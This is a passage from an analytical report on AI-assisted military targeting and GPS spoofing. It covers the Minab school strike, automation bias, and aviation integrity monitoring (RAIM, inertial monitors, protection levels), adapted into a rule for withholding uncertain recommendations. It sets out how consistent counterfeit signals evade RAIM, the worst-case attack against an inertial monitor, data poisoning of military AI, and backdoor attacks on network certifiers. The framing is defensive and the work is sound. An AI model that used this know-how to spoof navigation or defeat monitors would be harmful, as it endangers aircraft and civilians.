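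AI's role is less clear. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The base was a fixed target, probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, whereas AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the change, but it is not known whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

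However, The Decoder reports that Maven, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true. Maven might have taken the school from the existing list and assigned it a priority or a weapon, in which case it passed on an old human error. Defense One (2026) also cautions against treating Claude as the targeting system, since Claude is one component of Maven. The accounts published between March and July do not establish whether Maven recommended this target.

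The official inquiry could settle the question. Lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent said its first version was ready in April but Central Command held on to it. Members of Congress called for its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until then, most of what the public knew came from unnamed officials, some of whom may have had an interest in blaming another agency or the software.

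*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike in a longer series of such mistakes. In Afghanistan, American forces misidentified targets and killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in August 2021. This history suggests that such mistakes did not begin with AI. AI could still increase the risk, because a faster process can act on more bad records before anyone corrects them.

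Minab is a useful comparison for false position data because a coordinate shifted by spoofing and a label ten years out of date look equally sound on a planner's screen. It is not an example of false position data, since the missile needed accurate coordinates to hit the building and a perfect GPS check would not have changed the outcome.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after American forces introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. Supporters of Maven expect it to reduce mistakes, but the investigation found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm.

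The timing is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi acknowledges that information about which strikes used its algorithms remains classified, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes made with and without them. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes rose. More strikes would normally cause more civilian harm even if each one were as accurate as before. The early image-recognition models also differ greatly from today's Maven. The analysis is stronger as a reply to the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer, because that claim needs evidence of an improvement and this record does not provide it.

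Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's part is better documented. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is correct, the software correctly located the vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it.

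### Over-reliance on automated advice

Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. Psychologists have studied how well people catch the machines' mistakes. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

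When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When it gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65 percent of the time. Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than officers, but the same research group found similar errors among professional pilots.

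In a more recent experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then offered some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could increase over-reliance, although the participants were members of the public and faced no real danger.

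In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The battery shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. It also noted that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

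Even a careful operator with false position data is worse off than Skitka's students, who had correct instruments to look at. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes how AI takes over assembling the picture and leaves people to interpret it. In Pfaff's example, software identifies a tank, and an operator can confirm the identification by looking at the sensor data. But the operator would see the same tank if its coordinates were 400 metres out. To find that error, somebody has to compare the coordinates with an independent source.

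Such comparisons take time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A cell of 20 people, like the 18th Airborne's, would have 29 minutes of combined working time per target, from first look to final approval, if everyone worked round the clock. Central Command had more people and had prepared many targets in advance, but an error in the position of a newly found target would arise during the busiest hours.

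Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She explains in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) that the person who decides often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

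The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They want a named person to be accountable for each strike and people to review every AI-generated target at each stage. These measures would help with mistakes visible on the screen, but to catch a false position, reviewers would also need to know where the coordinate came from.

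### Data as a target

If commanders rely on software that analyses large amounts of data, an enemy can try to corrupt the data instead of destroying the sensors or the headquarters. In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. The more countries use such tools to guide decisions, the more an enemy gains by misleading them. Bresnick and Probasco add that the consequences could also affect civilian uses of data.

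*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, suggests that the United States could covertly degrade an enemy's AI by poisoning its training data, and must expect others to try the same. Such an attack requires some route into the training data. An enemy who spoofs GPS signals over a battlefield doesn't need that route or access to a classified network, because friendly units pass on the false positions as genuine reports.

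It is doubtful that an enemy could control the result. The enemy cannot see the map at the American headquarters, so it does not know whether an offset produced a merged track, a duplicate or an alarm. Panda's most damaging attacks on a simulated drone came from a search that could try repeatedly, which an outsider cannot do against Maven. Sources that do not use GPS may also contradict the false reports. Causing confusion is much easier than making the software recommend one particular wrong target, though, and it may be enough for an army trying to hide or gain time.

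No known public case shows spoofed position or time data causing Maven, or a comparable system, to make a wrong recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data among the ways such systems could fail, but cite no real incident. The conditions for such a failure existed in 2026, when GPS interference was widespread around the Strait of Hormuz while Central Command was using Maven to choose targets in the same region.

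The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because outsiders would have little chance of finding one. They would need to know what position data the software received, what it recommended and what was really there. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

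## Measuring and bounding navigation error: the integrity method of civil aviation

A targeting system needs an estimate of how wrong each coordinate it receives could be. Civil aviation has worked on this problem for decades, because pilots descending through cloud cannot see whether the position on their display is right. Aviation receivers calculate a limit on their own error and withdraw the position when that limit is too large for the manoeuvre. Engineers developed the method to handle faulty satellites and ordinary noise, and researchers have since studied how much of it still works against an attacker.

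### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy describes how large the error usually is, while integrity concerns the rare occasions when the error is dangerous and nobody gets a warning. A receiver that is normally right to within two metres but once a month is wrong by a kilometre without warning has excellent accuracy and poor integrity. A receiver that is normally ten metres out but always withdraws its position before the error reaches thirty metres would be better for landing an aircraft.

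The requirements depend on the operation. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms. The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and an effective warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the system declares a position usable while the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives in time. On an approach where the pilots must see the runway by a height of 200 feet, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres and the time to alert is about six seconds.

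Since nobody knows the true error in flight, the receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the true error exceeds without warning only with a stated small probability. If the errors follow a bell curve and no satellite is faulty, the calculation is

protection level = K × σ

where σ is the typical error (one standard deviation) and K depends on the permitted risk. For a risk of one in ten million, K is 5.33. With a typical vertical error of 3 metres,

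5.33 × 3 m ≈ 16 m

This protection level is well below the alert limit of 35 metres, so the aircraft may continue. If the satellites were badly placed in the sky and σ rose to 7 metres, the protection level would be 37 metres. The receiver would then have to withdraw the position, even if the actual error was only 2 metres.

The accuracy figure that an ordinary receiver displays, which is not a protection level, usually describes the typical error and assumes that every signal is genuine.

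### Satellite faults and RAIM

The 16 metres cover ordinary noise, but a satellite with a failing clock can cause a much larger error. Aviation therefore assigns each satellite a probability of being faulty. *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing* (Walter, Wang and Blanch, 2026) lists the fault probabilities that satellite operators have committed to. For GPS, the probability is at most one in 100,000 that a given satellite is faulty, and at most one in 100 million that a single cause has made several faulty at once. A satellite counts as faulty when its clock and orbit data make the measured distance wrong by more than 4.42 times the typical error it broadcasts, which usually means more than 10.6 metres.

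Walter and colleagues counted nine GPS faults between 2008 and 2025, no two of them at the same time. The committed rate of one fault per 100,000 satellite-hours would have allowed nearly fifty. The error from the worst fault, on 17 June 2012, reached 448 metres.

A receiver looks for such faults with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Finding position and time takes four satellites, so any further satellite provides a check. The receiver calculates a position from all the satellites, then recalculates it with each satellite left out in turn. If leaving out a satellite moves the position further than noise could, that satellite is suspect. Five satellites are enough to detect a single fault, but identifying the faulty one takes six (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2024, *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information*).

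Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues describe another form of RAIM in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft*. It compares the measured distances with those implied by the computed position and raises an alarm if the differences, taken together, exceed a threshold.

A possible fault makes the protection level wider. Suppose that leaving out satellite 7 raises the typical vertical error from 3 to 4 metres. When all is well, the two positions typically differ by

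√(4² − 3²) ≈ 2.65 m

To keep false alarms to one in 100,000, the receiver has to accept differences of up to 4.42 × 2.65, or 11.7 metres. A fault in satellite 7 could therefore move the full solution by that much without an alarm. The solution without satellite 7 is free of the fault but still noisy. Because the fault itself has a probability of only one in 100,000, the noise needs to stay within its bound in just 99 cases out of 100 to keep the total risk at one in ten million. The multiplier for that is 2.33:

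11.7 m + 2.33 × 4 m ≈ 21 m

The possible fault raises the protection level from 16 to 21 metres. If ten satellites could each fail in this way, the permitted risk would have to be divided among them, which would raise the protection level to about 24 metres.

The original RAIM gives no guarantee for altitude and assumes at most one faulty satellite. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that violated this assumption. For several days in 2002, an incorrect value in the correction for atmospheric delay caused errors of up to 16 metres on several GPS satellites at once. Advanced RAIM, which is still in development, combines several constellations, such as GPS and Galileo, and allows for simultaneous faults. It starts from a list of possible faults, each with a prior probability,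 and for each fault computes a position without the suspect satellites.

Adding satellites does not automatically tighten the bound. Large satellite errors are more common than a bell curve fitted to everyday errors predicts, so engineers use a wider curve that covers them. In worldwide simulations by Yan, Jin and colleagues, occasional large Galileo errors made this curve so wide that the standard method's vertical protection level exceeded 60 metres for GPS and Galileo together. A method that differed only in modelling the same errors more closely kept the level below 40 metres, and met the 35-metre alert limit more than 92 percent of the time.

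### Counterfeit signals that agree with each other

Suppose an attacker wants a receiver to compute a false position x′ and a false clock error b′. In the notation used for pseudoranges at the start, the counterfeit signal for each satellite *i* has to produce

ρᵢ = |x′ − sᵢ| + c·b′

Any four of these signals then give the same answer, x′ and b′. Leaving out a satellite changes the answer only by ordinary noise, so RAIM finds no fault. The protection level also stays small, because it depends on the satellites' positions and the assumed noise. A receiver could report a vertical bound of 16 metres around an altitude that is 400 metres wrong.

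RAIM tests whether the satellite signals agree. If the satellites fail independently, agreement is good evidence that the position is correct, but the errors are no longer independent when one transmitter imitates all the satellites. RAIM can still detect a cruder attack that falsifies only a few signals or makes them inconsistent.

A second antenna can help detect counterfeit signals. If they all come from one transmitter, two antennas on the same aircraft compute almost the same position, even though they are known to be several metres apart. Many aircraft already carry more than one antenna. An attacker could get around this check by using several transmitters, but that would cost more.

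Liu and Papadimitratos extend the comparison to other sources, including Wi-Fi, mobile phone networks and motion sensors. They assume an attacker may also control some of the networks. Their software computes many positions from different combinations of signals and checks whether the satellite position fits the rest. It detected spoofing more accurately than earlier methods on data collected in Kista, a district of Stockholm. But detection depends on having enough combinations free of false signals, and an army at the front may find that few networks still work and that it cannot trust all of them.

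Checking signatures is not yet a general solution. According to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), the vast majority of satellite navigation receivers do not support authentication.

### The inertial monitor

Inertial sensors offer a better comparison because they receive no outside signals. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) presents an FAA-funded design for a monitor that uses these sensors on landing aircraft. It also calculates how the monitor would perform against the most damaging attack the team could derive.

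The monitor needs no new equipment on an aircraft whose Kalman filter already combines satellite and inertial data. It uses the residual, the difference between each satellite measurement and the filter's prediction of it. A test of single residuals misses a false position that drifts slowly, because each step looks like noise. The monitor therefore adds them up over time:

q = r₁²/S₁ + r₂²/S₂ + … + rₖ²/Sₖ

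Here rᵢ is the residual at update *i*, and Sᵢ is the variance that normal noise would give it. The real monitor does this for all satellites together, but one measurement per update is enough to show the effect. Without an attack, each term averages 1, so after 280 updates q is about 280, with a typical spread of √(2 × 280), or about 24.

Suppose that spoofing adds a constant residual of half the normal size. No single update would look suspicious, but the spoofing adds 0.25 to q per update on average. After 280 updates, it has raised q by about 70, almost three times q's usual spread.

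An attacker wants the opposite, a large position error for a small rise in q. Tanıl and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls every satellite signal, knows the error characteristics of the aircraft's sensors and can follow the aircraft in real time. For any sequence of false measurements, their equations give the altitude error to expect and the rise in q to expect. They solved for the sequence that maximises

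(expected altitude error)² / (expected rise in q)

This determines the shape of the worst attack over time, but not its size. A larger attack is more likely to push the error past the alert limit and also more likely to set off the alarm. The researchers therefore searched for the size that gave the highest integrity risk. The search was simpler because they had proved that the current altitude error and q are statistically independent under their model, so that

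integrity risk = P(altitude error > alert limit) × P(q < alarm threshold)

Slow attacks are the hardest to catch. The filter constantly uses satellite data to correct the inertial sensors, so small errors in the first false measurements distort those corrections. By the time the false position is far from the true one, the inertial prediction has partly moved with it.

The test case was a simulated Boeing 747 on its final approach, with a vertical alert limit of 10 metres and two satellite updates a second. In one example the attack lasted 140 seconds and the attacker knew the aircraft's position perfectly. The worst attack produced an average altitude error of 9.7 metres and an integrity risk of 5.9 in a million, 59 times the one in ten million used in the earlier example. Against an attacker with perfect tracking, the monitor kept the risk below one in ten million for attacks shorter than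 135 seconds, but the risk became high as the attack grew longer.

Real attackers do not have perfect tracking. Gusts push an aircraft off its path, and its autopilot climbs or descends in response to the false altitude. The inertial sensors register this movement, so the counterfeit signals have to reproduce it, and the attacker must measure the aircraft's position from moment to moment. Any error in that measurement enters the counterfeit signals and makes the residuals larger. If the error raised the variance of the residuals by half, q would reach about 420 after 280 updates, almost six standard deviations above its normal value.

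In the simulation, the integrity risk stayed below one in a billion whenever the standard deviation of the attacker's tracking error was more than 4 millimetres. Tanıl and colleagues consider tracking that precise unrealistic with any existing combination of lasers, radar and cameras. The threshold is so low because satellite receivers can measure changes in distance to about a centimetre, and the monitor accumulates many such measurements.

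The result is encouraging for an airliner, but it rests on assumptions that matter for military use: a high-quality inertial unit, corrections from a ground station, and an attacker whose tracking errors are independent from one moment to the next. Errors that change slowly are harder to detect. Smoothing the tracking data would reduce the noise but also delay the attacker's estimate, which can create a new disagreement with the inertial sensors.

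The monitor also has to be running before the attack begins. In simulation, the risk fell when the attack started later. If the attack was already under way when the monitor started, the true worst case might be worse than the calculated one. This problem applies to a drone that its crew switches on inside a spoofed area, because false signals then set its starting point.

Another assumption is that the inertial sensors work. Nam, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates*, study the reverse case, in which the inertial unit is faulty and the satellite data are sound. Their monitor also uses residuals. A vehicle that must survive both spoofing and sensor faults needs a third source to tell whether the satellite data or the inertial unit is wrong. Their method requires only one filter, whereas the usual approach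 runs a separate one for each possible fault, so it would suit a small drone with little computing power. It performs somewhat worse than the usual approach, but the gap narrows as more measurements become available.

### Recovery and the cost of coasting

An alarm does not give the crew a correct position. By the time q crosses its threshold, false data have already entered the filter. The original monitor could not recover from this and did not produce a protection level.

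The research group later designed a version that does both. Besides the combined position, the navigation system keeps other positions that it updates from inertial data alone, which is called coasting. It starts a new one at each satellite update and runs it for a fixed time. If no alarm occurs in that time, the system saves the combined position from the end of the period as a safe starting point. When an alarm occurs, the system returns to a saved point and coasts from there.

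The design combines two checks. A rapid attack makes the combined position move away from the coasting one. A slow attack may not do so, but it lasts long enough for the attacker's tracking errors to accumulate. In simulations of an aircraft in cruise, the chance of missing an attack became negligible within a minute, even when the attacker's tracking error was only 10 centimetres.

The protection level now has to allow for two things: a false position that differs from the coasting one by just less than the alarm threshold, and the coasting position's own error. It is

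protection level = K₁ × σ_difference + K₂ × σ_coasting

For a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and a missed-detection rate of one in a million, K₁ is 4.42 and K₂ is 4.75. If the coasting position has a typical error of 5 metres, the typical difference between it and the combined position is also about 5 metres, because the combined position is normally far more precise. The protection level is then about 46 metres. With a typical coasting error of 1 metre, it would be about 9 metres, so the monitor has to complete its test before the inertial sensors have drifted far.

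After an alarm, the drift continues until the vehicle finds another trustworthy source. In the earlier example of inertial drift, a constant accelerometer error of 0.001 metres per second squared put the position 180 metres out after ten minutes. After five minutes the error is already

½ × 0.001 × 300² = 45 m

An accelerometer error of exactly 0.001 m/s² would take the position error past a 35-metre alert limit after about four and a half minutes. The protection level passes that limit sooner because it also has to cover unusually large errors. If 0.001 m/s² is the typical size of the accelerometer error, multiplying the resulting position error by 5.33 gives a protection level that reaches 35 metres in less than two minutes and 240 metres after five.

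Because the error grows with the square of time, an accelerometer ten times as accurate extends the usable time only by a factor of about 3.2. The 747 study assumed roughly such an instrument. By the same calculation, the protection level with that instrument would stay below 35 metres for about six minutes.

Errors at the start of coasting also matter. If spoofing has left the filter's speed estimate wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the position error grows by another 30 metres in five minutes, however good the accelerometer is.

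### A bound on time error

Clocks can also coast, keeping time without satellite signals. In *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (June 2026), Baweja tried to construct a protection level for time using data from Jammertest 2024, the Norwegian trials that also supplied recordings for the smartphone spoofing detector.

In one recording, counterfeit signals shifted a stationary receiver's clock by about 1.01 milliseconds. Throughout the attack, the receiver reported a time accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, so it understated the error by a factor of about 20,000. RAIM would have had little to detect, because all the signals carried nearly the same extra delay. In a system that locates radio transmitters from arrival times, an error of 1.01 milliseconds at one receiver would make the calculated difference in distance wrong by about 300 kilometres.

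Comparing satellite time with the receiver's own oscillator can miss a slowly drifting false time, because the receiver continually corrects that oscillator from the satellites. If the drift is slow enough, the oscillator drifts too, and the difference between them stays small. Baweja calculates that, for this receiver, the check would never detect a drift slower than about 11 nanoseconds per second, which adds up to 955 microseconds in a day. A receiver that relies on this check alone therefore has no finite bound on its undetected error.

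In the recording, the oscillator check raised an alarm only after 993 microseconds of error had built up. A check that calculates the clock error from each satellite separately and compares the results did much better. These results normally agree to about 22 nanoseconds, but the counterfeit signals did not match each other perfectly, so the check crossed its alarm threshold about 17 minutes into the recording, about four minutes before the error reached its full size.

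The timing protection level assumes that such a check has detected the attack and that the receiver has stopped following the satellites:

timing protection level = 5 × σ_check + σ_oscillator(t)

The first term is the largest offset that can pass the check undetected, about 111 nanoseconds here. The second is the oscillator's typical drift over the time *t* that detection and recovery take. The total is 114 nanoseconds when *t* is one second and 458 nanoseconds when it is 60 seconds. Baweja gives a range of 223 to 1,205 nanoseconds for the 60-second case because the recording was too short to measure how the oscillator behaves over longer times.

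This guarantee is much weaker than its name suggests to anyone who knows the aviation term. It leaves out the error that builds up before the alarm. In the recording, that error was between about 310 and 3,700 nanoseconds, depending on how one extends the clock's earlier behaviour, and the upper figure is several times the bound. A better-made transmitter might also keep its signals consistent enough to avoid the alarm, and nobody has measured how likely that is. Baweja states both limits, attaches no integrity risk to the bound and notes that it rests on one receiver and one test campaign. The bound's practical use is in planning, where it helps an engineer estimate how long a given oscillator can keep a radio network or a group of sensors within tolerance once an attack is known.

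### When an enemy chooses the fault

The strongest objection to using this method in war is that it starts from how often satellites fail by chance. A record of nine GPS faults in 18 years cannot be used to predict how often an enemy will attack. According to OPSGROUP, the number of flights spoofed each day rose from about 300 in the first half of 2024 to an average of 1,500 later that year. An enemy can also choose the moment when a false position does most harm, counterfeit every satellite's signal at once, and try again after a failure.

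Part of this objection has a simple answer: assume that the attack is certain. In the RAIM example, the fault in satellite 7 had a probability of one in 100,000. If the probability is 1 instead, the multiplier for the noise rises from 2.33 to 5.20:

11.7 m + 5.20 × 4 m ≈ 32.5 m

Treating a fault in one satellite as certain adds only about 11 metres to the protection level, which is still below 35 metres. The method fails when the enemy counterfeits every satellite's signal, because no genuine signals remain for comparison, and this is why the inertial monitor is valuable. Tanıl and colleagues calculated their integrity risk for an attack that is already happening and affects every satellite signal, so they did not need to guess how often attacks occur.

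Repeated attempts are a harder problem. If an enemy made 1,500 attempts a day, each with a one in 170,000 chance of success, one would succeed about every 113 days. The example is unrealistic, since each attempt would require perfect tracking of the aircraft, but the same arithmetic applies to any success rate. A force that expects thousands of attacks has to set a stricter limit on each attack's chance of success than an airline would set for a rare fault.

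An enemy may also do something that the model leaves out. For this case, Yan, Song and colleagues drew a useful distinction in October 2026 between integrity and credibility. Integrity means that the risk of using a dangerously wrong position without warning is low enough for a particular operation, and credibility means that there is good reason to believe the figures behind that judgment. A system can have a credible error estimate and still be unfit for an operation if the estimate shows that the error is too large.

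The figures rest on assumptions about normal errors, how errors depend on one another, which faults can occur and how likely each fault is. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a system's current error is small, but its stated uncertainty is too low to be credible because its designers overlooked a dependence between sensors. Military planners would make the same mistake if they treated the errors of several bombs as independent when the bombs all take their starting position from the same aircraft. Conversely, one dangerous error does not prove that the stated risk was wrong, because rare events do happen.

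Eighteen years of observations support the assumptions about satellite faults. Past attacks are much weaker evidence for assumptions about spoofing, because an enemy who learns how a monitor works can change tactics. A one-in-a-billion figure for spoofing is therefore only as credible as its assumptions about the attacker.

Civil aviation has already found one attack outside its original assumptions. Many aircraft use a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS), which broadcasts corrections to GPS and the data receivers use to calculate their protection levels. Aviation receivers trust these messages completely. Walter and colleagues explain that a forged message could move the computed position and shrink the protection level at the same time. They calculate that the error could reach 32 kilometres on the older of the two signal frequencies. GPS speed and acceleration would remain correct,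 so comparing them with inertial sensors would not reveal the attack. Cryptographic protection is still several years away.

Walter and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage in the meantime. Real GPS satellites seldom need large corrections, and two almost never need them at once. A receiver could therefore reject the whole SBAS signal if it contains unusually large corrections for two or more satellites, and exclude any single satellite whose correction is both abnormal and above 30 metres. This would reduce the possible error on the older frequency from 32 kilometres to between about 300 and 1,500 metres. Forged atmospheric corrections could still get through, as could false distance measurements from the SBAS satellite itself.

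A tighter check compares the SBAS position with one that RAIM computes without SBAS. If both are sound, their altitudes should differ by no more than the sum of their protection levels. With levels of 16 and 24 metres, a difference of more than 40 metres would indicate a problem. The check works only while the GPS signals are genuine.

Neither measure requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, and the same approach can work more widely. Designers can limit how far any one source may move the final position. They can also bound an inertial system's error from its last trusted fix, whatever the enemy transmits afterwards, provided that the fix was trustworthy and the system ignores satellite data from then on. The bound widens with time, but at a rate that engineers can measure before the war. Engineers can also calculate the chance that an attacker with stated abilities will succeed,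 as in the 747 study, but they cannot reliably estimate how likely the enemy is to attack or to stay within those abilities.

Even a sound bound on position error helps only if the software using the position can tolerate an error of that size, which the learned controller in Panda's simulations often could not.

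## From a bound on position to a bound on decisions

A military decision model needs a limit for each decision, similar to aviation's alert limit. This limit is the decision's tolerance, L, defined as the largest position error that would not lead to a worse decision. L is a working definition, not an established military term. The inequality and worked examples that use it are illustrations, not published results, and their distances are invented.

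### The tolerance of a decision

The earlier rule forbids recommending a strike within 300 metres of a school. If the reported distance is 400 metres, an error of less than 100 metres cannot change the answer, so L is 100 metres. If the reported distance is 310 metres, L is only 10 metres.

Now suppose that the software withdraws its recommendation whenever a timely warning about the position arrives. A wrong recommendation can then get through in two ways. Either the position error was above L and no warning came, or the error was within L and the recommendation was wrong for another reason. An error above L does not always do harm, so the first case is at most as likely as an unwarned error of that size:

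P(wrong) ≤ P(error above L without warning) + P(wrong and error within L)

The first term is aviation's integrity risk, with L as the alert limit. The second term covers wrong recommendations that have nothing to do with position. By the definition of L, a position error within L makes no decision worse, so they would have been wrong even with a perfect position. The strike on the school in Minab is an example, because its cause was an outdated record.

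If the first term is one in 100,000 and the second is one in 200, the total is at most 0.501 percent, and perfect navigation would lower that bound only to 0.5 percent. But in a spoofed area without a monitor, the first term could be close to 1, and better target records would hardly help.

Yan and colleagues point out that a risk calculated for a single moment is not directly comparable with a requirement for a whole operation. If each target carried an independent risk of one in 100,000, a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the American one against Iran, would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one error above L without a warning.

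### Convoys, tracks and strikes

A convoy choosing between two roads can tolerate a large position error. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres per hour and the roads take 60 and 75 minutes. A one-kilometre error in the starting point changes each journey time by at most 1.5 minutes. Even if the error lengthens one route and shortens the other, it would have to exceed five kilometres to make the slower road look faster. The same convoy can tolerate an error of only a few metres when it follows a cleared lane through a minefield.

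Merging two tracks correctly requires more accuracy. In the earlier example of two drones with typical errors of 10 metres, the software merged reports less than about 43 metres apart. If two different vehicles are parked 60 metres apart, an offset of 17 metres can be enough to make the software merge their reports into one track.

For a strike near civilians, L is the reported distance between the target and the civilians minus the required safety distance. If L is zero, no navigation system is accurate enough, and the decision has to rest on other evidence. The direction of the error also matters, because a target that is further from the civilians than reported does not violate the safety distance, although the weapon may miss it.

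Decisions also differ in how late a warning can come and still be useful. A convoy can turn around if its software detects the error after ten minutes, but a crew usually cannot recall a bomb after releasing it.

### Withholding a recommendation

The navigation system should pass its protection level to the decision model along with the position. The model should then run for every position within that bound, not only the reported one. The software should issue a recommendation only if it is the same for all of these positions. Otherwise, it should withhold the recommendation and ask for an independent position fix.

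Parts of this exist outside aviation. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), the mobile phone standard 3GPP Release 18 includes an integrity framework for positions. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) distinguishes a valid bound from a usable position. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit for an operation, the bound is still valid, but the system declares the position unavailable for that operation. A military network would need this distinction because the same position is used for decisions with very different tolerances, so the network should pass on the bound itself, not just a label of "good" or "bad".

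Suppose a drone has detected spoofing and is coasting on the inertial system from the earlier example, whose protection level reaches 240 metres after five minutes. The drone sees a target that it places 400 metres east of a school. The software has to decide whether the 300-metre rule allows a strike. It must also decide whether unit A, 3 kilometres to the north, or unit B, 3.6 kilometres to the south, is closer to the target. The table leaves out the camera's own error.

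| Time since the last trusted fix | Protection level | Possible distance from the school | Does the rule allow a strike? | Which unit is closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 86 m | 314–486 m | Yes | A |
| 5 minutes | 240 m | 160–640 m | Depends on the error: withhold | A |
| 6 minutes | 345 m | 55–745 m | Depends on the error: withhold | Depends on the error: withhold |

After five minutes the software can still name unit A, because an error of 240 metres changes the difference between the two distances by at most 480 metres. It can no longer recommend a strike. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which a system defers whenever its set of possible answers exceeds a fixed size. A fixed limit of 200 metres on position error would have blocked both decisions.

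Checking the whole set has a mathematical basis. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that decision makers who want a result they can count on with a stated probability should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome across the set of possible truths.

That rule ignores what happens if the truth lies outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add this case. If the truth lies outside the set with a probability of at most α, and the worst loss there is larger than the worst loss inside, then

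worst expected loss = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

Suppose that a strike costs 1 unit at worst if the position is within its bound and 10,000 if it is not, while waiting costs 5 either way. If α is one in 1,000, the strike has a worst expected loss of about 11, so waiting is better. If α is one in 100,000, the loss is about 1.1, so the strike is better. A bound of 86 metres is therefore of little use unless somebody also knows how often the error exceeds it. People have to choose the losses, because weighing civilian deaths against a missed target is a legal and moral question.

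It is less clear that showing the bound to an officer would help. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, write that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive", because a guarantee about average coverage may not match the person's goal. A hurried planner may not be able to tell from a circle around a target on the map whether the recommendation still holds.

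### The price of withholding

The first problem is the amount of computation. A grid with points 10 metres apart has about 1,800 positions within a 240-metre bound. If the position of a friendly unit is equally uncertain, the software has to check about 3.3 million combinations. Simple rules allow shortcuts, such as checking only the possible position closest to the school.

Neural networks are harder to check, because the answer might change in a small area between two grid points. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes certifiers, programs that try to prove that no input within a given range changes a network's answer. Exact proof is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is always fast. Faster certifiers never approve an answer that could change, but they sometimes fail to approve one that couldn't.

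The rule's second drawback is that it slows decisions. If it withheld a fifth of the recommendations for 340 targets a day, the American rate in the war with Iran, and each took half an hour to check, staff would need to work 34 extra hours a day. *Towards a Structural Framework for PNT Situational Awareness* (Proctor, 2025) proposes that organisations understand the current state of their position and time sources and project how it will develop. Such projections could reduce the delay. In the example, software could calculate that the bound will pass 100 metres after about three minutes and 14 seconds, and look for a landmark before then.

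Withholding answers makes spoofing more like jamming, because a false answer becomes a missing one. That is usually an improvement, but an enemy who only wants to cause delay can exploit the rule by raising doubt about positions. Lorenz and colleagues showed a related weakness in certifiers: an attacker who tampers with a model's training can make the certifier withhold most answers and so overload the fallback that handles those cases.

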